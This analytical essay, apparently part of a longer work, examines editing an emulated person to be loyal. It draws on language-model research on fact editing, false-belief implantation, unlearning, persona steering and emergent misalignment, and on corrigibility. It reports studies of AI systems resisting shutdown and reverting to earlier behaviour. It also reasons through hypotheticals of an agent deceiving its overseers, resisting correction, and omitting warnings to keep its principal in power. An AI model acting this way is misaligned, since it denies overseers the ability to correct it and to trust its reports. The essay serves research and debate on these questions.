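The restore step, which Shulman's scheme for loyal workers also uses, gives every edit the same starting point. The searcher doesn't need to know what an edit does inside the brain, but does need a way to choose which edits to try.

In a random search, each new edit is independent of the last. That works if good edits are common, but it is hopeless if several changes have to be right at once. Suppose the wanted motive requires four separate changes, and a random edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each one right. It would get all four right about once in a trillion (1,000⁴) attempts.

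An evolutionary search keeps the best edits, combines or slightly alters them, and tests the results. If each of the four changes improves the score on its own, the search can find them one at a time, in about 4,000 attempts in total. But if three of the changes make no visible difference without the fourth, the scores don't show which edits to keep, and the search does no better than chance. Success therefore depends largely on whether the test can detect a slight increase in loyalty from a copy's behaviour.

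A gradient-based search is more efficient still, because it calculates which way to change every parameter. Let θ be the list of all the emulation's parameters and S(θ) the score. The gradient, ∇S(θ), gives the effect on the score of a slight increase in each parameter. The search then takes a small step, of size η, in the direction that improves the score fastest:

θ_new = θ + η∇S(θ)

Finding the gradient by changing one synapse at a time would take about 100 trillion tests for a human brain, and all of them would be needed for each step. Automatic differentiation works backwards through the calculation to find the effects of all the parameters, using roughly as much computation as a few runs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new software for simulating brains supports this method. Engineers also use gradients to adjust language models.

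A controller could not always get usable gradients from an emulation. A neuron either fires or does not, so small changes to a synapse often have no effect until one suddenly has a large effect. Modellers can replace this jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the gradient, but the result is an approximation. Long runs are a more serious problem. Brain activity is probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow over time until the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of any real change. To work backwards through a run, the software also has to store or recalculate the emulation's successive states, and a single day contains 86 million milliseconds.

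The score must also depend smoothly on the emulation's activity, which rules out a yes-or-no score for whether she betrayed the director this year. If the controller could identify her cells for agreement, the score might instead measure how strongly they responded in the three seconds after the director's request. Gradients would therefore be most useful for shaping short reactions, but a person can react warmly to someone without being loyal to him.

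### How much random change can a brain take?

Brains tolerate a lot of disturbance. Hanson notes in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with signals between neurons. Some children live fairly ordinary lives after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebral cortex. Byrnes's blob, by contrast, breaks when someone changes random bits. The difference may depend on the kind of change. Slightly altering the strength of many synapses resembles the noise a brain always deals with, whereas changing the rule by which every neuron fires could stop the brain from working at all.

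If an emulated brain tolerates random changes well, more of the test copies would survive, but the search would not necessarily be easier. Most attempts to edit such a brain will also have little effect, and it may relearn its old habits. The searcher needs changes that alter one motive without affecting the person's skills, and nobody knows how rare these are.

Such changes may not be rare, at least for crude motives. Going by figures from Weintraub and colleagues, dopamine agonists may give a strong new desire to perhaps one in every ten or twenty Parkinson's patients. But the drugs act on a system the brain already uses for wanting things, so these changes are not random.

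For this reason, a sensible controller would search among simulated drugs before trying random changes to synapses. Alexander points out that a simulated drug could act on only one small region. Suppose there were 50 kinds of receptor to adjust, up or down, in each of 200 regions. That makes 20,000 possible edits and about 200 million pairs, few enough to try them all.

### Ten million tests a day

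Suppose a company tests edits by trial and error on 10,000 copies of Ana, each running at 1,000 times human speed, and each test takes one day of her own time. It can then run 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tests per calendar day. Suppose also that the test passes every successful edit but wrongly passes one failed edit in 10,000.

| Share of edits that work | Tests needed on average | Time needed | Failed edits that pass | Time lived by the copies |
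|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 2.4 hours | about 100 | about 2,700 years |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 100 days | about 100,000 | about 2.7 million years |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 274 years | about 100 million | about 2.7 billion years |

These inputs are invented, but they show how much the search time depends on the success rate, and nobody has good evidence of what that rate is. A company that could find a working edit in an afternoon at one rate would never find one at another. An unlucky search could also take much longer than the average. If one edit in a million works, the company would have to search for about seven hours to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

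The search would also use a lot of computing. According to Hanson's summary, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so these 10,000 fast copies would cost about as much as 10 million at human speed. Finding a one-in-a-million edit would therefore take as much computing as a million workers use in a day. The search would be worth the money only to a company that planned to run many edited copies.

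False passes are a bigger problem than the table may suggest. At the highest success rate, about 101 edits pass and only one of them works, so a company that picked one at random would have about a 1% chance of choosing it. If the other 100 passed by luck, retesting all 101 would probably leave only the one that works. But some might pass every time. For example, an edit might leave Ana's loyalties unchanged but make her more suspicious, so that she guesses she is being tested and acts loyal. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and to be especially loyal and reliable for that reason.

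### Why long-term loyalty is slow to test

A one-day test can show whether Ana still translates well, but not whether she will stay loyal for a year. Running more copies at once helps detect some kinds of disloyalty. If she would betray the director only for a large bribe, the company can offer the bribe to thousands of copies on their first morning. But if her loyalty fades slowly as she learns more about him, at least one copy has to live through the months that takes. At 1,000 times human speed, a year takes nearly nine hours and ten years take more than three and a half days, and running more copies doesn't shorten either.

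A search in which every test lasted a year would need 365 times as much computing. At one success in a million, it would take about five weeks instead of 2.4 hours. The company could instead give every edit the one-day test and run the year-long test only on the 101 that passed, which would add less than nine hours. But this works only if behaviour on the first day helps predict behaviour months later. A one-day test might reject an edit that makes Ana grow fond of the director gradually, and pass one that produces enthusiasm that wears off.

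A year-long test also needs a convincing world. At that speed, one day outside lasts almost three years for Ana, so she could not deal with real customers or talk to her real sister. The company would have to provide other people for her to meet. According to Hanson's summary, intelligent characters in virtual worlds are usually too expensive, because they would need minds of their own. If each copy of Ana needed five emulated companions, the test would cost about six times as much.

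### Combining search with partial knowledge

A controller would probably use both approaches. Scientists are likely to understand some parts of the brain long before the rest, and even rough knowledge can rule out most of the useless edits in a search. For example, the company might record which of Ana's cells respond when she thinks about her sister or her director. It could then use gradients to find small changes that make the two responses more alike, and test whether any of the resulting copies behaved more loyally.

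Alexander worries about a cruder combination, in which employers control the switches to their workers' reward centres. The company would have to find Ana's reward system, but that is much easier than finding a loyalty. It could then make her feel pleasure whenever she satisfied the director, and leave her brain to learn the loyalty. Byrnes's division of the brain into steering and learning parts suggests why this might work, since editing the steering part, which scientists understand, would gradually change the learning part, which they do not. But this would take time, and it might teach her to love the reward rather than the director.

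Trial and error would also produce knowledge. A company could use the results of ten million tests to train a program that predicts the effects of new edits. Alexander expects experiments on thousands of identical copies to speed up brain science generally. Findings about Ana's innate drives would probably apply to other people, though findings about her particular attachments might not.

The first emulations may be only partly copied from a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that researchers may use machine learning to fill in whatever they cannot measure. It describes an emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds but slowly diverges because it learns in an inhuman way. Such an emulation might be easy to adjust with gradient-based training. However, a controller who edited it would have trouble telling whether a later change in its motives came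 from the edit or from its faulty way of learning. The same method also might not work on a more faithful emulation.

### The copies that fail

If emulations are conscious, even the 2.4-hour search would create about a million people, run each of them for a day, and delete nearly all of them. Together they would live through about 2,700 years. Most of the edits might do very little, and those copies would spend an ordinary day at work before the company deleted them. Other edits could cause panic, confusion, pain or the loss of language. If 1% of the edits caused severe distress, the copies would spend a combined total of about 27 years in that state.

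Ana never agreed to the search, and every copy would start the day remembering that the company had promised to leave her in peace. Her copies may therefore not think of deletion as mere forgetting, as someone who volunteers for a short task might. Thinking of it that way would also only make deletion less bad. A copy who spends her one day in terror has still suffered, even if another copy lives on happily.

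The company could reduce the suffering by watching each copy's brain activity and stopping the test at the first sign of distress. It would need to know what distress looks like in Ana's brain and care enough to check. A search that scores only loyalty and output could make matters worse, because it would favour any edit that stopped her complaining, including one that left the distress in place. Hospitals made a similar mistake when they counted quieter lobotomy patients as improved.

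Better knowledge of the brain would reduce the number of failed copies, but researchers might have to experiment on emulations to get it. Alexander says that the risk of killing the patient and the objections of governments now hold back experiments on living brains. An experimenter could restart a dead emulation from a saved copy, which removes the first obstacle. Governments would have as much reason to object as they do now, unless they decided that the copies were not people.

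## What does editing artificial neural networks show about editing a mind?

No emulated person exists yet, but researchers routinely edit language models, which are artificial neural networks that have learned to predict how a text continues. What a model has learned is spread over billions of parameters, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Anyone who has the model's file can read or overwrite any parameter, and can save, copy and restart the model, much as a controller could with an emulation. Researchers only partly understand how these networks encode information, as is also true of brains.

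Researchers have used this access to change facts a network has learned, erase its knowledge and alter its character. The company that runs Ana, the emulated translator, might want to do all three to her.

### Rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, an unfinished sentence about the location of the Space Needle and recorded its internal activity as it answered "Seattle". They then scrambled the building's name, which usually made the answer wrong, and repeated the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the original activity at one point in the network. Restoring activity in the last layers helped recover the correct answer, as expected so close to the output. More surprisingly, restoring it in the middle layers, at the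 end of the building's name, also helped.

The team treated part of a middle layer as a look-up table, W. The table turns a key, k, which stands for the subject, into a value, v, which carries what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method (Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME) finds the building's key, k\*, and uses gradients to search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the table to

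Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the method uses it to disturb other entries as little as possible. Λ is scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. ROME combines partial knowledge with search, using tracing to identify a likely location for the edit and a search to find the value to write there.

In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited model almost always assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96% of reworded questions. The edits left most facts about similar subjects unchanged. But each edit worked in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris would need a second edit to list it among the landmarks of Paris. The model also generated false details that fit the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it generated text crediting him with the first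 vaccine.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact hardly helped predict which layer to edit, although earlier results had seemed to support finding a fact and changing it there. They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME normally edits, but ROME could still change them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts. This may be because information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

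Hase and colleagues tested only simple facts in fairly small models, but their result is a reason to doubt that a controller would have to find Ana's memory of the promise before changing what she says about it. The controller might find a place where edits work without ever learning where the memory is.

### Edits that look better than they are

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods by asking edited models ordinary questions and judging the whole answer. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it wrote, and had ignored anything it wrote after the answer should have ended. When it had to finish by itself, an edited model might repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, or give the right answer and then add something false.

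When models were edited repeatedly, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits, because each new batch of edits damaged the earlier ones. The models also lost much unrelated knowledge. A controller who altered Ana's memories one at a time could have the same problem, since her memories would share cells and synapses.

Editing a fact also often fails to change what logically follows from it, as *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found in small, old GPT-2 models. *CRANE* (2026) describes further problems in models that handle images as well as text and reason in words before they answer. Some edits break the reasoning itself. In other cases, the reasoning identifies a contradiction between the edit and the model's other knowledge, and includes arguments against the edit. The methods that changed the parameters deeply enough for edits to generalise were also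 the ones that broke the reasoning.

Edits may generalise better in newer models. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) calls progress on generalisation "far from satisfactory", but reports that several older methods generalised unexpectedly well when researchers applied them to the latest models and chatted with the edited versions. It also argues that the examples used to make an edit do not determine how the model will behave on more complex tasks. Even when an edit works, therefore, a controller cannot tell in advance how far its effects will reach.

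### How deeply can a model hold a false belief?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a higher standard for success. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally much like things it had learned normally. They then tried to implant 24 false claims in the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 by three methods. The first was a persuasive instruction at the start of the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent surgical editing method like ROME. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, for which they had another model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, and then trained Llama on them.

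Surgical editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim but not a coherent belief. Instructing a model to hold a false belief worked until somebody argued with it. Training on documents did much better. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) used that temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Models trained this way generally kept their false beliefs through four rounds of debate with a second model, even when told to doubt what they had been taught. In a separate test on a reasoning model, more time to think made little difference.

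How fully a model adopted an implanted falsehood depended heavily on how plausible it was. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate implanted falsehoods from truths using the model's internal activity. It could distinguish most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events.

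A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models to accept whatever appears in a marked list of facts at the start of a conversation. This worked better than an ordinary instruction. A controller might like being able to switch a belief on and off this way, but so far these beliefs have given way under repeated push-back more easily than those trained in separately.

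The most successful method is hardly an edit in the sense used here, because nobody chose which parameters to change. The researchers supplied a consistent body of false evidence and relied on the model's usual way of learning, much as the mouse experimenters relied on the animal's own brain to form new connections. The equivalent for Ana might be months of staged experience in which nobody had promised her anything. She would probably remember those months, though, while a language model generally can't recall the documents it learned from. Her memory of negotiating the contract may also be as basic to her as gravity is to a physics student, in which case the false belief would belong to the fragile group.

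Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts. They did not test beliefs about what is right or what one ought to do, which are closer to loyalty.

### Removed or only hidden?

Developers sometimes want to erase things from a model, such as private information or instructions for making weapons. They usually do this "unlearning" by training the model to stop giving the unwanted answers while keeping its performance on everything else. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

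Researchers usually test whether a model has forgotten something by trying to bring the knowledge back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes experiments on a small Llama model that scored 0% on questions about the material it had been made to forget. When it was retrained on 10% or 30% of that material, it recovered a substantial part of the rest. In most cases, even retraining on harmless data brought back some of the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that information can remain in a model's internal activity after the model has stopped giving the answer.

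*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why retraining can undo unlearning. A model's internal activity varies a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Unlearning changes the dominant directions, and retraining easily changes them back. Unlearning was harder to reverse when it targeted the minor directions.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a stronger result. After a model had unlearned five topics, the researchers retrained it on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. So an edited network doesn't have to keep a recoverable copy of everything it has lost. But a failed attempt at recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better method may recover it.

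An emulated person would go through something like retraining every day, even if nobody attacked her. If Ana's memory of the promise were only suppressed, a conversation with her sister about their plans for next year might bring it back, as the fast flashes of light brought back fear in Nabavi's rats. She might also work out that there must have been a promise, without remembering it. The company would not want either to happen, and would have trouble telling which one had happened.

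### Turning a trait up or down

For character, the closest thing to a dial is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method can start from a plain description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Software prompts the model to answer questions in a way that shows the trait and in a way that does not, and records its internal activity, h, each time. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

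v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

While the model writes, researchers can then replace h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so it resembles a drug more than surgery, and the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector. They can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activity points in the vector's direction.

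The method can make a model less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that it matched or beat written instructions for personality traits, but that coherence scores fell to 49, compared with about 88 with instructions. Models often lost track of the question and just performed the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence broke down sooner and more steeply when researchers pushed a small model towards an extreme persona than when they pushed it towards neutral behaviour. The model's score on a standard test of knowledge hardly changed. If the same were true of Ana, a vocabulary test would not reveal the damage.

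Traits may also be hard to change separately. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions for the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology, were not independent of one another. Other researchers have combined directions successfully, at least when they were nearly at right angles. Making an emulated person more agreeable might therefore change some other trait too.

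Steering did much worse when the model had to imitate a particular public figure, which requires knowing about the person as well as copying their manner. Loyalty also requires knowledge of a particular person, so this evidence suggests it would be easier to make Ana obliging to everyone than devoted to her director.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked out as interesting,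 but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. After training on secure code, one of these two completed a sentence about a friend's betrayal with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described tracking the friend down with a gun.

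Most models had nearly mastered the insecure code before their behavior changed more broadly. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped early, kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining. That may be right for the models they tested, but "avoided" here means that they found no significant difference in their own tests, and researchers can only test for side effects they have thought of.

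*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why training a model on code can affect its behavior on other subjects. Before any harmful training, a model with 14 billion parameters was given identical answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one. The difference in its internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model already had a general representation of what sort of person is speaking. Blocking that pattern throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without harmful training, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

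Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. After training, three attempts to remove the misaligned disposition by editing the parameters failed. Nadaf's paper is a preprint about one model, and its comparison of insecure code with the security-course version did not reproduce the difference Betley found in the model's answers. But other work points the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models with different harmful training and found that three of the five most important attention heads (components that pass information between words) were in the same places every time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies from question to question, and that a model's activity before the training helps predict where it will occur.

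If the company edited Ana to mislead one rival's negotiators, and her mind generalised as these models do, she might become more deceitful in general and deceive the director too. The same tendency could also help a controller. If Ana already has some general readiness to take another person's side, a small edit might use it, and the controller would not have to build a loyalty from nothing.

### How far does the comparison with brains go?

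Two of these findings depend little on how a language model is built. People can make an edit work in a large network that they do not understand, and an edit can pass the obvious tests while leaving most of what is related to it unchanged. Brains are unlikely to be easier to judge from outside. It is less certain that changing one trait in a brain would change others, as it can in a language model. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people and can produce many characters, so training on a little bad code may shift it towards a worse one. Ana has one character, formed over one life, and may not have a worse one for an edit to bring out.

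Most language models stop changing once training ends, but Ana's synapses would keep changing, which could gradually erase an edit or add to it. The company could freeze them, but then she would learn nothing new, and she would be of limited use as a translator if she couldn't remember the previous day's instructions.

A language model has no body, hunger or hormones. If Byrnes is right that a largely hardwired part of the brain supplies our goals and rewards, that part would keep influencing what an emulated person wants after the edit. A controller might make Ana content to work alone, but her need for company could make her restless again within weeks.

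Brains and artificial networks are also built differently. ROME treats a particular kind of layer as a lookup table, and nobody knows of a part of the brain that an editor could treat the same way. Persona vectors depend on traits matching simple directions in a model's activity, and human traits may not match brain activity so simply.

### Tough against noise, sensitive to a push

Engineers can delete many of a neural network's connections, round off its parameters or add noise, and it will often still work. Some supporters of brain emulation see this as a hopeful sign that a rough copy of a brain might be good enough, since brains already cope with a lot of noise and ought to be at least as robust.

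Sceptics reply that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a mistake that affects every cell in the same way adds up. A normal dose of LSD weighs about a ten-thousandth of a gram, and only a small part of it reaches the brain, yet it can change how someone perceives and thinks for hours. An emulation with one chemical signal slightly off throughout might go wrong in the same way. The optimists answer that LSD has visible effects even on a few neurons in a dish, so modellers could catch that sort of error by comparing small pieces of the emulation with real tissue. They can find out how many such checks it would take only by trying.

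Both sides could be right about how the same brain would respond to editing. Nadaf also tried adding a random pattern to the model's activity, equal in size to the persona pattern, and it had almost no effect. A mind that responded this way could survive a fairly careless scan and many random edits, yet still change considerably after a small edit in the right direction. Even rough knowledge of that direction would therefore help a controller a lot.

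## Is making an emulated person obedient a case of the alignment problem?

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making a capable AI agent reliably pursue what its designers, or the people it works for (its principals), intend. An emulated person such as Ana is also a capable agent, and a company that edits her to obey its director takes on the same tasks. It has to specify what obedience means, get that motive into her mind, make it hold in situations nobody has tried, and check that she isn't pretending. The experiments on mice and language models mostly concern the second task. The other three would remain even if the company could easily write any motive into her brain.

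The comparison is limited because AI researchers often hope to align a system with the interests of people in general, whereas the company wants to align Ana with one man. If the company succeeded and the man was corrupt, she would be a danger to everyone else.

### "Obey the director"

Suppose the edit works, and Ana sincerely wants to obey the director. Then the board dismisses him. He says the vote was invalid, and both he and his replacement send her instructions. If the edit attached trust and affection to her memories of the man, she will probably side with him, perhaps even after he joins a competitor. If it attached them to his office, she has to work out who holds it, and she may end up agreeing with a court against the people who run her hardware. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI systems that act on their own. It points out that one system may serve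 its developer, the firm that deploys it and the user, whose interests can conflict, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance.

The director's orders need interpreting too. He might tell Ana to make sure no client complains about a translation, which she could achieve by translating well or by deleting the complaints. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues warn in *Corrigibility* (2015) that capable agents will find solutions that meet the letter of a goal but violate its spirit. They cite an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Ana would not misunderstand the director this way, because she knows what people usually mean. But he might want her to do either what he had in mind when he spoke or what he would ask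 for if he knew what she knows. If she follows the second rule, she may ignore an order she thinks is foolish and believe she is obeying him.

Orders can also conflict. In January the director tells Ana never to release a confidential draft, and in June, under pressure from a client, he tells her to release one. The later order usually takes precedence, but perhaps not if he was drunk or being threatened when he gave it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. A submissive Ana would obey a thief who had broken into the director's account.

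If Ana wants to obey this particular director, she also has a reason to keep him in his job, because once he leaves she will have no more of his orders to follow. She might soften the letters she translates from angry shareholders, or leave out an auditor's warning. He never asked for this and might be horrified. The company could forbid such tricks, but only the ones it had thought of.

### Accepting correction

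When the company finds out, it will want to edit Ana again, and she may resist. Soares and colleagues explain that an artificial agent will usually get more of what it wants if it keeps wanting it, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, even if it knows its designers gave it the wrong ones. By the same reasoning, if Ana is devoted to the old director, she would oppose an edit that transferred her devotion to the new one.

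Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction despite this incentive. At a minimum, it must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage;
4. preserve their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

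*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a narrower target than the whole of human morality. Yet even a shutdown button is hard to specify. In a simplified version of the model that Soares and colleagues use, an agent gets value v if it carries on working, and value c if someone presses the button and it shuts down. If p is the probability that someone presses it, the agent expects

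(1 − p)v + pc.

If c is lower than v, the agent gains by making a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the people in charge. If c is higher, it gains by making a press more likely, and might misbehave on purpose. Making the two equal removes both incentives in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all their requirements. For Ana, the equivalent would be not minding whether the company changes her loyalties, but then she would hardly be devoted to the director, since she wouldn't mind if she stopped caring about him.

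Indifference can also make an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long a coin-collecting game lasts. In one example, the game ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game and collect more coins. An indifferent agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long game offers, so it collects fewer on average. If Ana were equally indifferent to her future at work, she might neglect anything that brings no benefit until next month.

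*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this loss. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block changes to its goal without losing any reward for doing so. It then pursues that predicted reward short-sightedly, so it gains nothing by actually blocking the changes. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goal as a written instruction. But the method needs a goal that designers can state and replace, and nobody has found such a goal in a person.

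Thorstad thinks people have exaggerated how hard it would be to shut down a dangerous AI system. He says some arguments that agents will resist shutdown are based only on what an agent wants before anyone has made a request. His dog wants to eat things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. He also rejects the assumption, in a proof by Krakovna and Kramar, that an agent's training is no guide to what it will do in new situations. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. The experimental evidence for resistance is also limited. Schlatter and colleagues found that three leading AI models avoided a shutdown in the middle of a task 88% to 95% of the time, but researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions or explaining the reason for the shutdown.

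This is encouraging for the company up to a point, since most human employees leave when their employer dismisses them. But Thorstad is asking whether agents would refuse to stop when about to cause a catastrophe, and he accepts that they won't always do what we want. The company wants much more from Ana than avoiding catastrophe. And if it explained that the next edit was meant to make her forget a promise, she would probably become more determined to refuse.

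Controlling Ana might not require her agreement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) lists three conditions under which an agent might accept constraints that it would otherwise overcome. The agent might genuinely value accepting them, but this is "the alignment problem restated, not resolved". Its design might make escape impossible, or it might lack the ability to escape. The last condition does not help with the superintelligent systems that the paper discusses, but it describes Ana fairly well, since she has a human's abilities and runs on a computer that the company can turn off. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a clever enough system may find a way. This worry is serious for a thousand fast copies with access to the company's accounts, but less so for a single translator.

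### What a human mind makes easier

Ana already has the concepts that the edit relies on. Designers of an artificial system have to worry about whether its idea of an order, or of harm, matches theirs, but Ana learned these ideas growing up among people. She has also been loyal before, and humans become attached to employers and causes without any editing. The company also knows what sort of person it is starting with, and can learn more by testing copies of her.

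A reader made a similar argument in reply to Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading*, an essay about the dangers of emulated people. The reader expected that researchers who could read and write every part of an emulated brain could produce something far more aligned from it than from a relatively unfamiliar neural network. The reader called the idea "pretty dystopian", but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

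*Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that a person's best servant might be an emulation of that person. Its author expects that his emulation would remain attached to him and share his aims, even if it ran much faster. He thinks this would hold for some people but not all, and that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original. On this view, the director should have himself scanned and leave Ana alone. But his emulation would share his wish to be in charge, and it couldn't translate.

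All these advantages depend on how much of the brain the emulation includes. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may be the easiest part to emulate because it is relatively uniform. It is also easier to check whether an emulation can solve problems than whether it gets angry at the right times. A company in a hurry might therefore emulate the cortex and leave out much of what lies beneath it, including systems that supply drives and rewards. If those systems make people care about one another, an Ana emulated this way could translate but would have no capacity for loyalty to redirect. The company would then be working with a mind that has unfamiliar motives, much as AI designers do.

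### What it makes harder

Dearnaley argues that emulated people would not be aligned with others, because humans are not. Having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires satisfied, which is unusual enough that we have a special word for it, love. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks and police. In his view, a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would value its own survival only as a means of helping others, a standard that even very good parents fail to meet. He concludes that aligning an emulated person would be technically harder than aligning an AI, and that persuading emulated people to allow it would be a political problem as well.

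Dearnaley sets this standard for minds with superhuman power. A translator does not have to meet it, and employers routinely get good work from self-interested people. But he is right that a scan of Ana would contain her goals and not the director's. She loves her sister, wants to rest and remembers what the company promised. Any of these could give her a reason to refuse an order. If the company weakened all her existing attachments to make room for the new one, it might damage the capacity for loyalty it hoped to use.

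She can also think about her own motives. If she notices that she would do anything for a man whose company broke its word to her, she may decide that her devotion makes no sense and stop acting on it, as people sometimes do with an infatuation. The company could try to make her dislike examining her motives, but that might also make her worse at noticing her mistakes, and a good translator has to notice them.

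### Loyalty that wears off

Even if Ana accepts her new loyalty at first, she may lose it through value drift, a gradual change in what an agent wants as it learns and acts. She could return to her old motives or develop new ones that neither she nor the company intended.

Language models sometimes show the first kind. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that models which developers had trained to behave well tended to return to their earlier behaviour when they received further training. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, of which the weaker stretches more. A model learns from an enormous body of ordinary text, D₁, and then from a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, D₂. In their simplified mathematical model, further training disturbs what the model learned from each set by an amount Δ that is inversely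 proportional to the size of the set:

|D₁|Δ₁ ≈ |D₂|Δ₂

If the first set is a thousand times larger, the good behaviour changes about a thousand times as much as the rest. A surprising consequence, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that more deeply aligned models revert faster, because training has moved them further from their stable starting point.

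The equation does not apply directly to Ana, because an edit is not a set of examples and brains learn differently. But the reason behind it may still apply. Thirty years of experience support her love for her sister, while an edited loyalty might have little support beyond the edit itself.

Ordinary work can also move an agent's values somewhere new. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that models' values changed early in training on collections of conversations, even though the purpose of these collections was mainly to teach the models to follow instructions. Different collections produced different values. In the same way, a year of translating for an aid charity might change Ana differently from a year of translating for an arms dealer. (Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic example.)

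Drift is not inevitable, though. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared models before and after training on particular tasks. Of 60 comparisons, 32 showed no meaningful change, 18 showed a shift and 10 were unclear. Training that rewarded correct answers caused much less drift than training on examples to imitate. The company could also limit Ana's drift by restarting her from a saved state.

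Some drift would be hard to notice because it looks like obedience. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which long training on harmless instructions made models more prone to flatter their users. If Ana gradually learned to tell the director what he wanted to hear, he might think the edit was working better than ever. The same paper describes a model that seemed aligned in conversation after extra safety training but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks. The conversational tests missed this because they were too similar to the training.

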